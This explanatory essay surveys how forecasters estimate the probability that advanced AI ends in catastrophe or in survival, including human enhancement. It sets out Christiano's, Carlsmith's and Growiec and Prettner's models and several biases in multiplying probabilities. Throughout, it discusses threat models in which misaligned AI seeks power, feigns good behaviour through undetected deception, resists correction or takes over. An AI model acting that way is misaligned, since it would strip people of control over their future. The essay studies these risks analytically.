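# The probability of non-catastrophic long-run outcomes of advanced AI, including human enhancement

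## What is being estimated and how the outcomes are divided

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Researchers, forecasters and AI companies disagree widely about its long-run outcome. Some expect human extinction. Others expect ordinary prosperity with faster economic growth, survival in a world that AI systems govern, or a future in which people have altered their own bodies and minds and perhaps joined them to machines. A non-catastrophic outcome is one in which humanity, or successors it chose, survives with its long-run prospects intact, though people disagree about whether survival under AI rule qualifies. Published probabilities differ partly because they refer to different events, so the events must be defined before the probabilities can be interpreted.

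### Basic terms

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in every cognitive field. Economists more often speak of transformative AI, which Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, define as AI that lets unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than people can. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or humanity intend. Developers can intend things that are bad for everyone else. Growiec and Prettner exclude such cases by counting an AI as aligned only if its goals fit the long-run flourishing of humankind.

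Extinction means the death of all humans, with no successors that people chose or became. This definition excludes cases where humans turn into something else, a distinction the philosopher Nick Bostrom draws in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). He separates dying out with no replacement from turning into new life forms too different to count as *Homo sapiens*. Heavily re-engineered descendants might consider their world a triumph, even though a taxonomist would class *Homo sapiens* as extinct.

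An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's long-run prospects. Bostrom introduced the idea in *Existential Risks* (2002) as an outcome that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists three such endpoints: biological extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose meaningful influence and the means of regaining it. AI takeover means that AI systems that do not share human values come to govern the world, whether or not people die.

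Human enhancement means using genetic, medical, neural or digital technology to raise human abilities or lifespan beyond the natural range. *Destiny and Desire* (Blackford, 2021) distinguishes it from medicine as technology that increases capacities that were not diseased. The distinction is blurry in practice. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) introduces the enhancement of human nature with two technologies already in use, the stimulant modafinil and the cochlear implant, but most people would call the cochlear implant medicine because it lets deaf people hear.

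Merging with AI is enhancement in which AI becomes part of a person's thinking, for example through a brain-computer interface. Whole-brain emulation, or uploading, runs a detailed copy of a particular brain on a computer. In the procedure Bostrom describes, microscopes scan a preserved brain slice by slice. Software then reconstructs the network of neurons from the images and combines it with models of how each type of neuron behaves, and a large computer runs the result. An upload could duplicate itself in minutes or hours and might think thousands of times faster than a biological brain.

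### Subjective and conditional probability

Advanced AI has not happened yet, so nobody can calculate the probability of a good or bad outcome from past cases. Probabilities in this field are therefore subjective, meaning that they measure, from 0 to 1, how strongly someone expects an event. A subjective probability above 0 can be reasonable even if the event was impossible all along. Bostrom gives the example of the first atomic bomb test, which some people at the time worried would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because, given what was known then, disaster deserved some probability.

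A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened, written P(B | A). The chain rule uses conditional probabilities to build up the chance of several things happening together:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

As an invented example, suppose someone gives an 80% chance that people survive advanced AI, a 75% chance that they keep control if they survive, and a 50% chance that they become enhanced if they survive and keep control. The probability of all three is then 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5, or 30%. Each factor after the first is conditional on the earlier ones, so the 50% applies only to worlds in which people have survived and kept control. The same person might give a very different figure for worlds that AI systems run.

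### What remains after subtracting p(doom)

P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability that AI ends in catastrophe. One minus p(doom) is the chance that doom, as that person defines it, does not occur, which is different from the chance that things go well. People also define doom differently. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) presents p(doom) in its main text as the risk of human extinction from losing control of superintelligence, but in a footnote it quotes Wikipedia's wider definition, the probability of "existentially catastrophic outcomes".

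Public estimates show this mixture. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the probability of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Because these estimates cover different outcomes, we can't use them to tell who is more pessimistic.

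Taken at face value, Hubinger's 10% leaves up to 90% for all other outcomes, and the estimate doesn't break that remainder down. It includes extinction after the first ten years, a takeover that leaves people alive, superintelligence never arriving, and every future that anyone hopes for. It also includes a totalitarian regime that AI has made nearly impossible to dislodge. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) classes this possibility as a form of "lock-in", meaning that some important feature of the world stays fixed for an extremely long time.

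Bostrom's 2002 paper describes a "direct" method for estimating humanity's chance of success, which assigns a probability to each way of failing and subtracts their sum from one. The method works under his definition of failure, which includes every outcome that falls permanently and drastically short of what humanity could have become. But this definition makes the probability depend on a value judgement. Two people who agreed on every fact about the next million years could still give different probabilities if they disagreed about whether a comfortable world that never changes is a success or a disaster.

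A figure can also mislead if readers overlook its condition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines the probability of avoiding its endpoints given that an AI-related catastrophe has begun, with separate values for extinction, loss of civilisation and loss of human agency. The chance of avoiding all three can be no higher than the chance of avoiding any one of them. These probabilities don't cover gradual disempowerment without an acute disaster, so humanity could be likely to avoid all three endpoints after a catastrophe begins and still be likely to lose control of its future slowly without one.

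### A worked case from 2023

In April 2023 Paul Christiano, who had earlier led alignment work at OpenAI, answered several versions of the question separately, which few people have done. He estimated a 22% chance of an AI takeover, a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI being built (AI able to make human labour obsolete), and a 46% chance that humanity somehow irreversibly messes up its future within those ten years.

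These figures overlap, and Christiano supplied enough detail to take them apart. The 22% for takeover consists of 15 points for takeover by systems that humans build and 7 for a later takeover by smarter systems that those systems build in turn. Of the 20% for mass death, 11 points come from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism. The 46% is the sum of the 22 points for takeover, the 9 for deaths without takeover, and another 15 for spoiling the future in some different way; his examples include a permanent dystopia and unwise commitments. Rearranged so that no outcome appears twice, the estimate looks like this:

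| Outcome | Points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| AI takeover, and most people die | 11 |
| AI takeover, and most people live | 11 |
| No takeover, but most people die | 9 |
| No takeover, most people live, future spoiled in another way | 15 |
| None of the above | 54 |

Of the 46 percentage points Christiano assigns to bad outcomes, 20 involve mass death and 26 do not. Counting only deaths gives an 80% chance of "survival", but almost a third of that 80% consists of futures he considers ruined. If a takeover occurs, his table implies a 50% chance that most people die (11 out of 22 points). He does not break down the remaining 54 points, which could include ordinary prosperity, radical enhancement, or a disaster in year twelve.

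The table looks more precise than the estimates behind it, as Christiano himself pointed out. His total for the first ten years includes 7 points for a later takeover that happens "some day further down the line". If none of that probability fell within the ten years, the total would drop from 46% to 39%. He also calls the 9 extra points "extinction" when adding them up, although "most humans die" is a different event. He said that only the 15% for takeover by human-built systems had much to do with his day job, and that readers should treat all the figures as having "0.5 significant figures". He wrote that he might say 50% on one day and 66% or 33% on others. If the 46% varied that much, the unexamined remainder would range from about a third to two thirds.

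In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano to its board and to its Safety and Security Committee. In a statement quoted by Axios, he wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects that "we will permanently lose control of it", and that most people could then die. The statement includes no number and is conditional, so comparing it with the 22% would require his probability that people do build superintelligence without solving alignment first, which the quoted passage does not give. The 2023 figures are best read as an example of how such an estimate can be broken into parts, and are a poor guide to what he believes now.

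Estimates of p(doom) can be misleading when they are quoted without their definitions. For example, Growiec and Prettner place Christiano at about 50% in a range of such estimates. Their formula defines doom as extinction or permanent disempowerment after AI systems have taken over, but Christiano's 2023 estimate for takeover was 22%. The 50% is much closer to his 46% estimate, which also covers wars, dystopias and bad decisions.

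### Ways of dividing the future

Outcomes that share 100% of the probability must not overlap and must cover every possibility. If they overlap, the same future is counted more than once and the total can exceed 100%. If they leave something out, the listed outcomes receive probability that belongs to possibilities nobody wrote down. A catch-all category fills such gaps, at least formally, but overlap is harder to fix. Even a division with neither fault can distort the estimates, because people tend to give a category more probability once it is split into parts.

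Bostrom's 2002 division covers only disasters. A "bang" is sudden extinction. In a "crunch", humanity survives but never develops into posthumanity, his word for a society of technologically highly enhanced beings. In a "shriek", a posthuman world achieves only a narrow range of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation arises but gradually loses the things people value. Each class has its own entry for something unforeseen, which covers any gaps, but one cause can fall into several classes. For example, a badly programmed superintelligence is listed both as a bang, in which it kills everyone, and as a shriek, in which it takes over and carries out faulty goals.

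This scheme requires enhancement for success, so a humanity that stays permanently unenhanced has suffered a crunch, however rich and peaceful it is. But enhancement can also cause failure. Bostrom's leading example of a shriek is an uploaded person who improves their own mind, uses those improvements to make further ones, gets far ahead of everyone else, and then stops others from uploading. He leaves open whether "desirable" means desirable for people now alive. If it does, he notes, a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years late would count as a disaster, since almost all of them would be dead.

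In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom divides all possible futures, good and bad, into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. These categories describe levels of development and don't imply that a higher level is better. The threshold for posthumanity is also much looser than in 2002. Any one of several conditions is enough, including a population above one trillion, a life expectancy above 500 years, or a large share of people with cognitive abilities more than two standard deviations above the present human maximum. More than a trillion people with ordinary bodies and brains would count as posthuman without being enhanced, so the probabilities of posthumanity and enhancement are not interchangeable. Enhancement also appears under extinction, as the case where humans become something else, but Bostrom discusses such cases under posthumanity.

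The probabilities of these outcomes depend heavily on the time horizon. In recurrent collapse, civilisation falls and rises again indefinitely. If each cycle has a 10% chance of ending this pattern, through either extinction or a rise to a posthuman level, the chance that the pattern survives fifty cycles is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Bostrom's general point is that the pattern eventually ends with probability one unless the chance of ending it shrinks fast enough from cycle to cycle. Plateaus become less likely with time for a similar reason, while the cumulative probability of extinction can only rise. Forecasts for 2100 and for the next hundred thousand years can therefore give very different probabilities and both be right.

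Baum and colleagues sort outcomes by the path civilisation takes. On a status quo trajectory it stays broadly as it is, on a catastrophe trajectory it suffers major harm, on a technological transformation trajectory some breakthrough puts it on a fundamentally different course, and on an astronomical trajectory it spreads into space. They think few scenarios fall outside all four classes. They accept that the classes overlap, since a breakthrough could lead to a catastrophe or to expansion into space. Probabilities for the four classes therefore need not add up to 100%, though this isn't a problem for organising research, which was their purpose.

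Biological enhancement and uploading both count as technological transformation, alongside AI itself, and the class includes both good and bad results. Baum and colleagues also define "human civilization" as any civilisation that traces back to the present human population, including one led by beings that humans engineered, so they don't have to decide whether its inhabitants a million years from now are still human. This definition is too broad for estimating survival. Read literally, it includes a civilisation of AI systems that had killed their makers, even though Baum and colleagues list AI getting out of control among the catastrophes. The definition lacks a requirement that people either chose their successors or became them.

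### A decision tree for AI

Growiec and Prettner, economists in Warsaw and Vienna, divide the outcomes with a chain of yes-or-no questions. Transformative AI arrives within some chosen period with probability p₁. If it arrives, it takes over the decisions that matter, with no possibility for humans to interfere, with probability p₂. If it takes over, it is misaligned with probability p₃. If it is aligned at the start, it may still fail to be corrigible, with probability p₄. A corrigible AI, in their sense, corrects its picture of human welfare as new facts come in and keeps it intact while improving itself. Without that property, an AI might cause some pollution whose danger becomes apparent only later, and then resist any change of course. There are thus two routes to doom, and the chain rule gives

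p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are one half, the two routes to doom contribute 12.5% and 6.25%, for a total of 18.75%. Of the remaining 81.25%, 50 points are worlds in which transformative AI never arrives, which Growiec and Prettner call "more of the same". Another 25 points are worlds with faster growth in which humans still make the decisions. The last 6.25 points, a third of the probability of doom, are what they call "cornucopia", in which an aligned and corrigible AI runs a fully automated economy for human benefit.

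They also offer sample values that roughly reproduce estimates by well-known figures, with a warning not to attribute the components to those people. Three of the samples have a p(doom) between 15% and 20%. Multiplying out the other branches shows how little they otherwise share:

| Sample scenario (p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄) | No transformative AI | AI arrives, humans keep control | Cornucopia | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
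| "Radically Agnostic" (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 25% | 6% | 19% |
| "Machines of Loving Grace" (1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5) | 0% | 70% | 10.5% | 19.5% |
| "Grok Will Know Better" (1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 0% | 20% | 65% | 15% |

Someone who holds the middle view expects people to keep running the world, while someone who holds the last view expects benevolent machines to run it. Their p(doom) estimates alone would not show this difference.

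Every fork is a yes-or-no question, so each outcome falls on exactly one branch. The division is this simple partly because Growiec and Prettner assume that AI poses no existential risk without a takeover, though they acknowledge that accidents and deliberate misuse would add to the total. They also use "takeover" for any case in which AI makes the key decisions, even if the AI is benevolent. Christiano reserves the word for AI systems that do not share human values, so the p₂ in the tree should not be set equal to his 22%. Doom in the formula includes permanent disempowerment, so it covers a world where people live on comfortably under a misaligned AI as well as one where everybody dies.

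The tree has no branch for enhancement, partly because of how the paper describes people. It contrasts software, which anyone can copy at no cost, with human cognitive powers, which it treats as tied to brains that nobody can copy. Uploading, if it works, removes that contrast. The paper mentions technology-augmented humans once, to say that AI capabilities will outgrow them, and gives this as a reason to expect a takeover to be irreversible. That may well be right, but it is an assumption about which technology will advance faster, and that question deserves its own branch.

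### Why enhancement does not fit in one box

Futures in which people survive in a very different form can otherwise have almost nothing in common. *60+ Possible Futures*, an online collection that its compiler describes as a brainstorm, sorts short scenarios into eight groups according to whether humanity builds AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly the same thing as advanced AI), whether people survive, and what life is like afterwards. One group covers futures in which people survive but are "very different humans". It includes "Neuralink AI", where brain-computer interfaces improve until people in effect become the AGI themselves, and "The Age of Em", where much of the population lives as uploads. It also includes "Torturing AI", in which an AI torments billions of copies of people forever.

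Enhancement also appears well outside that group. In "Pivotal act by cyborgs", people raise their own intelligence until they can find and carry out an action that makes it impossible for humanity ever to build AGI, and the compiler files this among the futures without AGI. Conversely, two zookeeper scenarios are classified separately even though who holds power and the AI's goals are the same in both. In each, humans build an unaligned AGI whose goals, for some reason, include keeping a few of them. The compiler puts the scenario where it keeps them in the flesh under survival with things "somewhat normal", and the one where it keeps their minds in a simulation under "very different humans".

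One reader of the list objected that the scenarios are stereotypes and that the real future would probably be a blend, with AI and human enhancement developing together and people enhanced to different degrees, some of them left behind. The objection would also apply to a single yes-or-no category for "enhanced humanity", because enhancement comes in degrees and may reach only part of the population.

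The workable alternative is to estimate the probability of enhancement within each branch. In the invented example above, there was a 30% probability that people survive, keep control and become enhanced, and a 20% probability (0.8 × 0.25) that they survive under AI rule. If one in ten of the worlds under AI rule also contained enhanced people, that would add 2 points, and the overall probability of enhancement would be 32%. This total does not distinguish enhanced people who keep control from those who live under AI rule, although their lives would be very different.

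The order of events matters too. In the example enhancement comes last, so it cannot affect whether people survive. If it arrives before superintelligence, as in the cyborg scenario, it may change the odds of survival itself, and it has to move to the front of the chain:

P(survival) = P(enhanced first) × P(survival | enhanced first) + P(not enhanced first) × P(survival | not enhanced first)

An estimate that includes enhancement only at the end in effect assumes that survival is equally likely with or without early enhancement. People who favor early enhancement generally do so because they think survival is more likely with it.

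## Whether extinction or survival is the likelier default

Most estimates of the long-run outcome start with the chance that people survive advanced AI, and published estimates of the chance of disaster range from under 3% to over 90%. Much of this gap comes from disagreement about the default, meaning the outcome to expect if nobody does anything exceptional. If disaster is the default, people have to solve many problems to survive, and any one left unsolved could lead to disaster, whereas if survival is the default, disaster happens only after a long series of failures, and preventing any one of them is enough to avert it.

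### The narrow-target argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment non-profit, argue that extinction is the likelier default in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). "It" is superintelligence developed with methods like today's. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the book's online supplement, they call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. They add that the book's title is a warning and doesn't express certainty, like shouting "You'll die!" at a friend about to drink poison.

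*Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, named after a fictional AI in the book, summarises the core of the book's argument. The argument is that as AIs become more intelligent, they increasingly take their own initiative and pursue their own ends. Those ends differ at least slightly from what anyone asked for, and even small differences are enough to make the AIs prefer a world without people. The book then argues that humanity would lose the resulting conflict.

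The argument for the claim about ends is that training rewards behaviour, and many different motives can produce the same behaviour. In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that has learned to paint a barn red. It might care about smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from the owner, and its work would not show which. They compare this with evolution, which "trained" humans to reproduce but left them with drives that only loosely track reproduction. In an online poll, they asked whether people would pay $1 for a million children to be born with one of their chromosomes. Genetically, that equals having about 21,739 children, yet 48.9% of more than 1,500 respondents said no. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the poll too seriously, since the sample came from Yudkowsky's Twitter followers and the offer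 came from "a shady superbeing".

For the same reason, friendly chatbots don't reassure them. They think a chatbot's current behaviour reflects a balance between many inner drives, at one level of intelligence and in one kind of environment. A smarter AI with more control over its surroundings could settle into a different balance, just as people who can choose their food eat very differently from their ancestors.

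The next premise is that keeping humans alive and free is almost never the best way to achieve a goal. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* considers an AI that loves symmetry. Humans are symmetrical, but the AI could rearrange their atoms into something more symmetrical. If it had some odd standard that only humans met, it could clone the most symmetrical person and discard everyone else. It would have no reason to let the clones run around, because storing them with fewer resources would let it make more. Farmers who wanted eggs treated chickens in much the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI would keep people alive and well only if it cared about them directly, "at least a little".

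The remaining premise is that a superintelligence gets what it pursues. The chapter on this premise, "We'd Lose", covers how an AI confined to computers could threaten people and how quickly it could develop decisive technology (*Resources for Chapter 6*). Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* points to a tension between Yudkowsky and Soares's belief that some systems are too complex for anyone to predict in detail, however clever, and their expectation that a superintelligence will master biology well enough to invent new life forms rapidly. This objection weakens the case for a sudden AI victory through untested biology more than the case for human defeat in general. Katja Grace's reconstruction of the standard argument, in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, also includes a route in which AI systems gradually accumulate power and resources.

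Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity could solve alignment by trial and error if it had enough attempts, but that a failed attempt with superintelligence might leave nobody to try again, as Adler explains in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Survival therefore requires many things to go right the first time. Soares, who has put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%, says that society has to leave a careful developer enough time, researchers have to foresee every lethal technical problem, and managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure.

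The argument is weakest in moving from goals that differ from the intended ones to goals that include no concern for people. The barn and evolution examples support expecting a difference, but they provide much less evidence about whether an AI that learned from human writing, and that developers trained to be helpful, would lack even a little concern for people. The next section discusses whether a little concern would be enough for people to survive under misaligned AI.

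### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, instead listed what has to happen for a catastrophe to occur by 2070. He considered AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they would gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science or military strategy. He gave each step a probability conditional on the earlier ones. The last two columns below follow from his figures by multiplication and subtraction.

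| Step | Probability given earlier steps | Chance of getting this far | Points that leave the chain here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 35 |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 13 |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 20.8% | 31.2 |
| Some seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.3 |
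| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 8.1 |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 0.3 |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith differs most from Yudkowsky and Soares in his reasons for the middle steps. Like them, he expects it to be very difficult to make an AI that would never seek power in any situation. But he thinks developers only need an AI that doesn't seek power in the situations it actually meets, and they have some control over those situations. An AI that feigns good behaviour needs a particular combination of long-term goals and undetected deception, and he is unsure how common that will be. He also expects smaller accidents to serve as warnings, and points out that an accident causing $1 trillion of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would still be far from disempowering everyone.

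About half of the 95 points outside the catastrophe come from worlds where nobody can build such systems by 2070 or nobody has a strong reason to. These worlds are not evidence about whether alignment is easy. Someone who is now certain that people will have both the ability and a strong reason to build such systems by 2070, but keeps Carlsmith's other values, would put the probability of catastrophe at 9.9%. Another 8 of the 95 points come from worlds where AI systems do enormous damage while seeking power but humanity stops them from taking over completely.

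In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%, without publishing new values for the steps. He had already warned that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and that low and high values for the steps gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. He also described the product of the six probabilities as a lower bound, because a power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of the six steps were false.

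Carlsmith's 5% and the book's near-certainty are estimates of different events. The book's estimate is conditional on someone building superintelligence, while Carlsmith's includes the chance that nobody builds even his less demanding kind of system by 2070. His catastrophe also covers disempowerment without death. Adjusting for the different conditions raises his figure to 9.9%, which is still very far from "overwhelmingly more likely".

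### One product, two opposite readings

An argument that multiplies the probabilities of several steps can favour either default. Suppose there are six steps, each with an 80% chance given the ones before it. The chance of all six is 0.8^6, or 26%. The chance of survival is therefore 74% if catastrophe requires all six steps, but 26% if survival requires them.

The two readings differ in what they assume happens after a failed step. If the steps lead to catastrophe, any failure is assumed to mean survival, and if they are requirements for survival, any failure is assumed to mean catastrophe. Both assumptions are extreme. Suppose instead that when a step fails, the outcome at the end of the chain still has a 30% chance of happening by another route. The probability of that outcome then rises from 26% to 0.26 + 0.74 × 0.3, or about 48%. The chance of catastrophe is now 48% if the chain leads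 to catastrophe and 52% if it leads to survival. The gap between the two readings shrinks from 48 percentage points to 4, although every step still has an 80% chance.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster, raised a related complaint in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He thinks people should ask how humanity could reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely, as a board-game player looks for a winning position. Carlsmith's steps encourage readers to ask whether a particular AI would disempower humanity, but avoiding catastrophe requires that no developer ever deploys one that does, which is harder. Carlsmith agreed that reaching such a low-risk state matters, but replied that estimating the chance of a near-optimal future would also mean considering misuse, mediocre outcomes and risks unrelated to AI.

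Lifland also estimated the six steps, at 65%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%, which multiply to 30%. He gave the same values as Carlsmith for the first and last steps, but his moderately higher values for the other four made his total almost six times as large. Breaking the path to catastrophe into steps therefore doesn't by itself guarantee a low estimate.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks many low estimates commit what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone lists many stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them to get a small number. The standard example in *Multiple Stage Fallacy* is a 2015 article by the forecaster Nate Silver, who thought Donald Trump had to pass six stages to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at most a 50% chance at each stage, and so at most a 2% chance overall. By late March 2016,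 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

One cause of the error is that people don't raise their estimates for later stages enough when they imagine the earlier ones succeeding. If Trump has won four times against expectations, the model that predicted four defeats is probably wrong about the fifth contest too. People also forget that an outcome can happen without passing through every stage. And they tend to choose probabilities near the middle of the range, so listing more stages almost automatically lowers the product.

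Multiplying the initial probabilities of several steps can greatly understate the chance that all of them succeed, because each success can be evidence that the later steps will succeed too. In an invented example with six steps, it is equally likely that every step has a 95% chance of success or that every step has a 65% chance. The first step then has an 80% chance, but the chance that all six succeed is (0.95^6 + 0.65^6)/2, or 41%, compared with 26% if every step stayed at 80%. Five successes are strong evidence for the 95% case and raise the chance of the sixth to 91%. The same correction applies whether the steps lead to survival or to catastrophe.

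In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, criticized a philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog. The blogger had estimated the chances of five things that could each prevent a takeover: 10% that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents, 70% that ordinary training makes them safe, 70% that better methods work if it doesn't, 60% that people shut the systems down after a near miss, and 20% that the AI couldn't win anyway. Multiplying the chances that each one fails gives a 2.6% chance that all five fail (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8).

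Bentham's Bulldog answered that every figure was explicitly conditional on the earlier safeguards failing. Harms replied that stating a condition doesn't ensure that someone has imagined it properly. He also listed omitted routes to disaster, such as gradual disempowerment and a single rogue system holding humanity hostage. The dependence between the safeguards is a problem for the 2.6% estimate. If both ordinary training and better methods have failed, alignment is hard, and the AI may well be good at hiding its misalignment. The chance of catching it in time should then be lower than the 60% it appears to be now.

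Harms showed that the method can exaggerate doom just as easily. Suppose humanity has to survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, and a forecaster with no special knowledge of any year gives each a 99% chance of survival. Multiplying these gives a 37% chance of surviving all hundred years (0.99^100) and a 63% chance of doom. Soares accepts a similar limit on his own list of requirements. Meeting one would be evidence of a competence that helps meet the others, so adding requirements can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence.

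Carlsmith discussed these biases in his original report. He restated the argument with only three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He gave this little weight because he was used to the six-step version and had tried to keep his answers consistent. He also noted that a shorter argument can hide necessary conditions. A direct guess at the final answer avoids multiplication but may overlook them altogether.

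### The unpacking effect

Splitting an outcome into alternatives causes the opposite error. People usually assign more total probability to a category when they judge its parts separately, which psychologists call the unpacking effect. In 1994 Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported an experiment in which Stanford students estimated how likely a random death in the United States was to have various causes. The average estimate for "natural causes" was 58%, but the averages for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%. The total for unnatural causes likewise rose from 32% to 53%, so all the separate estimates added up to 126%.

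People may also give a catch-all category too little probability. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people diagrams of the reasons a car might not start. When the researchers removed major causes, people shifted far too little of the missing probability to "all other problems".

Either side can benefit from this. Extinction will seem likelier when people read ten separate stories of how AI could kill everyone than when they read only the word "extinction", and ten stories of how alignment might succeed will do the same for survival. Yudkowsky attached this warning to *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome, what will be the reason?*, a prediction market that lists many routes to a good outcome. Treating the routes as independent quickly inflates the estimate further, since ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that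 at least one occurs. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* makes the same comparison between the two errors.

The experiments show that people's answers depend on the wording, but not that the shorter wording is right. Someone asked only about extinction may overlook a serious possibility that a list would bring to mind. A suspiciously long list is therefore a poor reason to discard the estimate, though it is worth checking whether the items overlap and whether the opposite outcome got equal treatment.

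### What a full probability tree would fix

A full tree, like Growiec and Prettner's, follows every answer at every fork to an outcome, so it does not count unfinished branches toward either extinction or survival. Carlsmith's chain drops the 31 percentage points for worlds where building aligned systems is not much harder than building misaligned ones. In a full tree, those worlds would lead to further forks, because people could still misuse aligned systems, or a careless developer could deploy an unsafe one. A failed requirement for survival would also lead to further questions, such as whether anyone notices and whether there is time to shut the system down.

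Causes that affect several steps should come near the start of the tree. If the tree first splits on whether alignment is generally easy or hard, all the later probabilities can differ between the two cases, as in the 95% and 65% example. The tree should also divide good and bad outcomes in equal detail, to limit the unpacking effect. A tree built this way shows which disagreements change the answer, but the probabilities still have to be estimated.

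Whether people can recover from AI failures seems to be one of the most important questions in judging if extinction or survival is likelier. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the reasoning behind opinions about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, 87 of the conclusions were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral, and the two sides differed mainly over causes and forecasts. In one comparison, Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, agreed about the current state of the technology and that extinction would be unacceptable. They disagreed about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people can recover from failures. In a tree of possible outcomes, the assumption about recovery determines what follows each failed step.

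The podcast data don't suggest that optimists depend on especially long arguments. Across all topics, pessimistic conclusions had an average of 5.85 supporting premises and optimistic ones 5.47. These are counts of the premises speakers offered, not of the events that must occur for a conclusion to come true.

### The case that alignment is easy

The strongest reason to treat survival as the default is that training may work well. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argued this in a 2023 essay, *AI Is Easy to Control*, and put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%. Developers can read and change every number inside a neural network, and training adjusts all of them directly towards the behaviour developers want, whereas evolution had no such access to human brains. Developers can also test an AI in a huge variety of situations at little cost. Critics usually reply that a developer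 can inspect billions of these numbers without finding out what goal they produce.

*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* argues that training a model for a particular task resembles selective breeding more than natural selection. A dog breeder has an aim and can respond when a litter turns out badly, whereas evolution had no aim of making people want more descendants. This weakens the inference from human contraception to AI disobedience. The breeding analogy doesn't fully answer the barn example, because a breeder also selects on visible behaviour, and no breeder has had to deal with animals more intelligent than people.

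Training data offer another reason for hope. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, his reply to the book, Carlsmith observes that language models learn from vast amounts of human writing before developers shape their behaviour. They therefore acquire concepts such as honesty and harmlessness early, and later training can build on these. By contrast, natural selection could not have made humans desire genetic fitness directly, because until recently nobody had the concept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* (2023), thinks it would usually take some effort to separate great intelligence from the values that normally come with education.

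However, understanding a value is different from holding it. The same essay compares the problem to *King Lear*, in which two daughters know exactly what their father wants to hear, but this knowledge does not make them love him. It also raises the possibility that a human-like mind might be interested in torture, whereas a machine that wants only paperclips would not be. The essay imagines that a random superintelligence has a 99% chance of causing extinction and a 1% chance of supporting human prosperity. One that learned from human data might have a 90% chance of supporting human survival, a 9% chance of causing extinction and a 1% chance of causing suffering. Survival would be far more likely with the second, but the essay calls it uncertain which is preferable.

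Grace questions whether small errors in an AI's values would be disastrous. Image generators learn from examples to produce human faces without omitting features such as noses, so perhaps AI could learn human values just as closely. The reply is that generating a typical face is a less demanding test than searching for the image that scores highest on a face detector, which can produce something no person would recognise as a face. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about a superintelligence that searches just as hard for the world that scores highest on its goals. Grace also doubts that useful AI systems will pursue goals so single-mindedly, and if they don't, a slight error in their values should do less damage.

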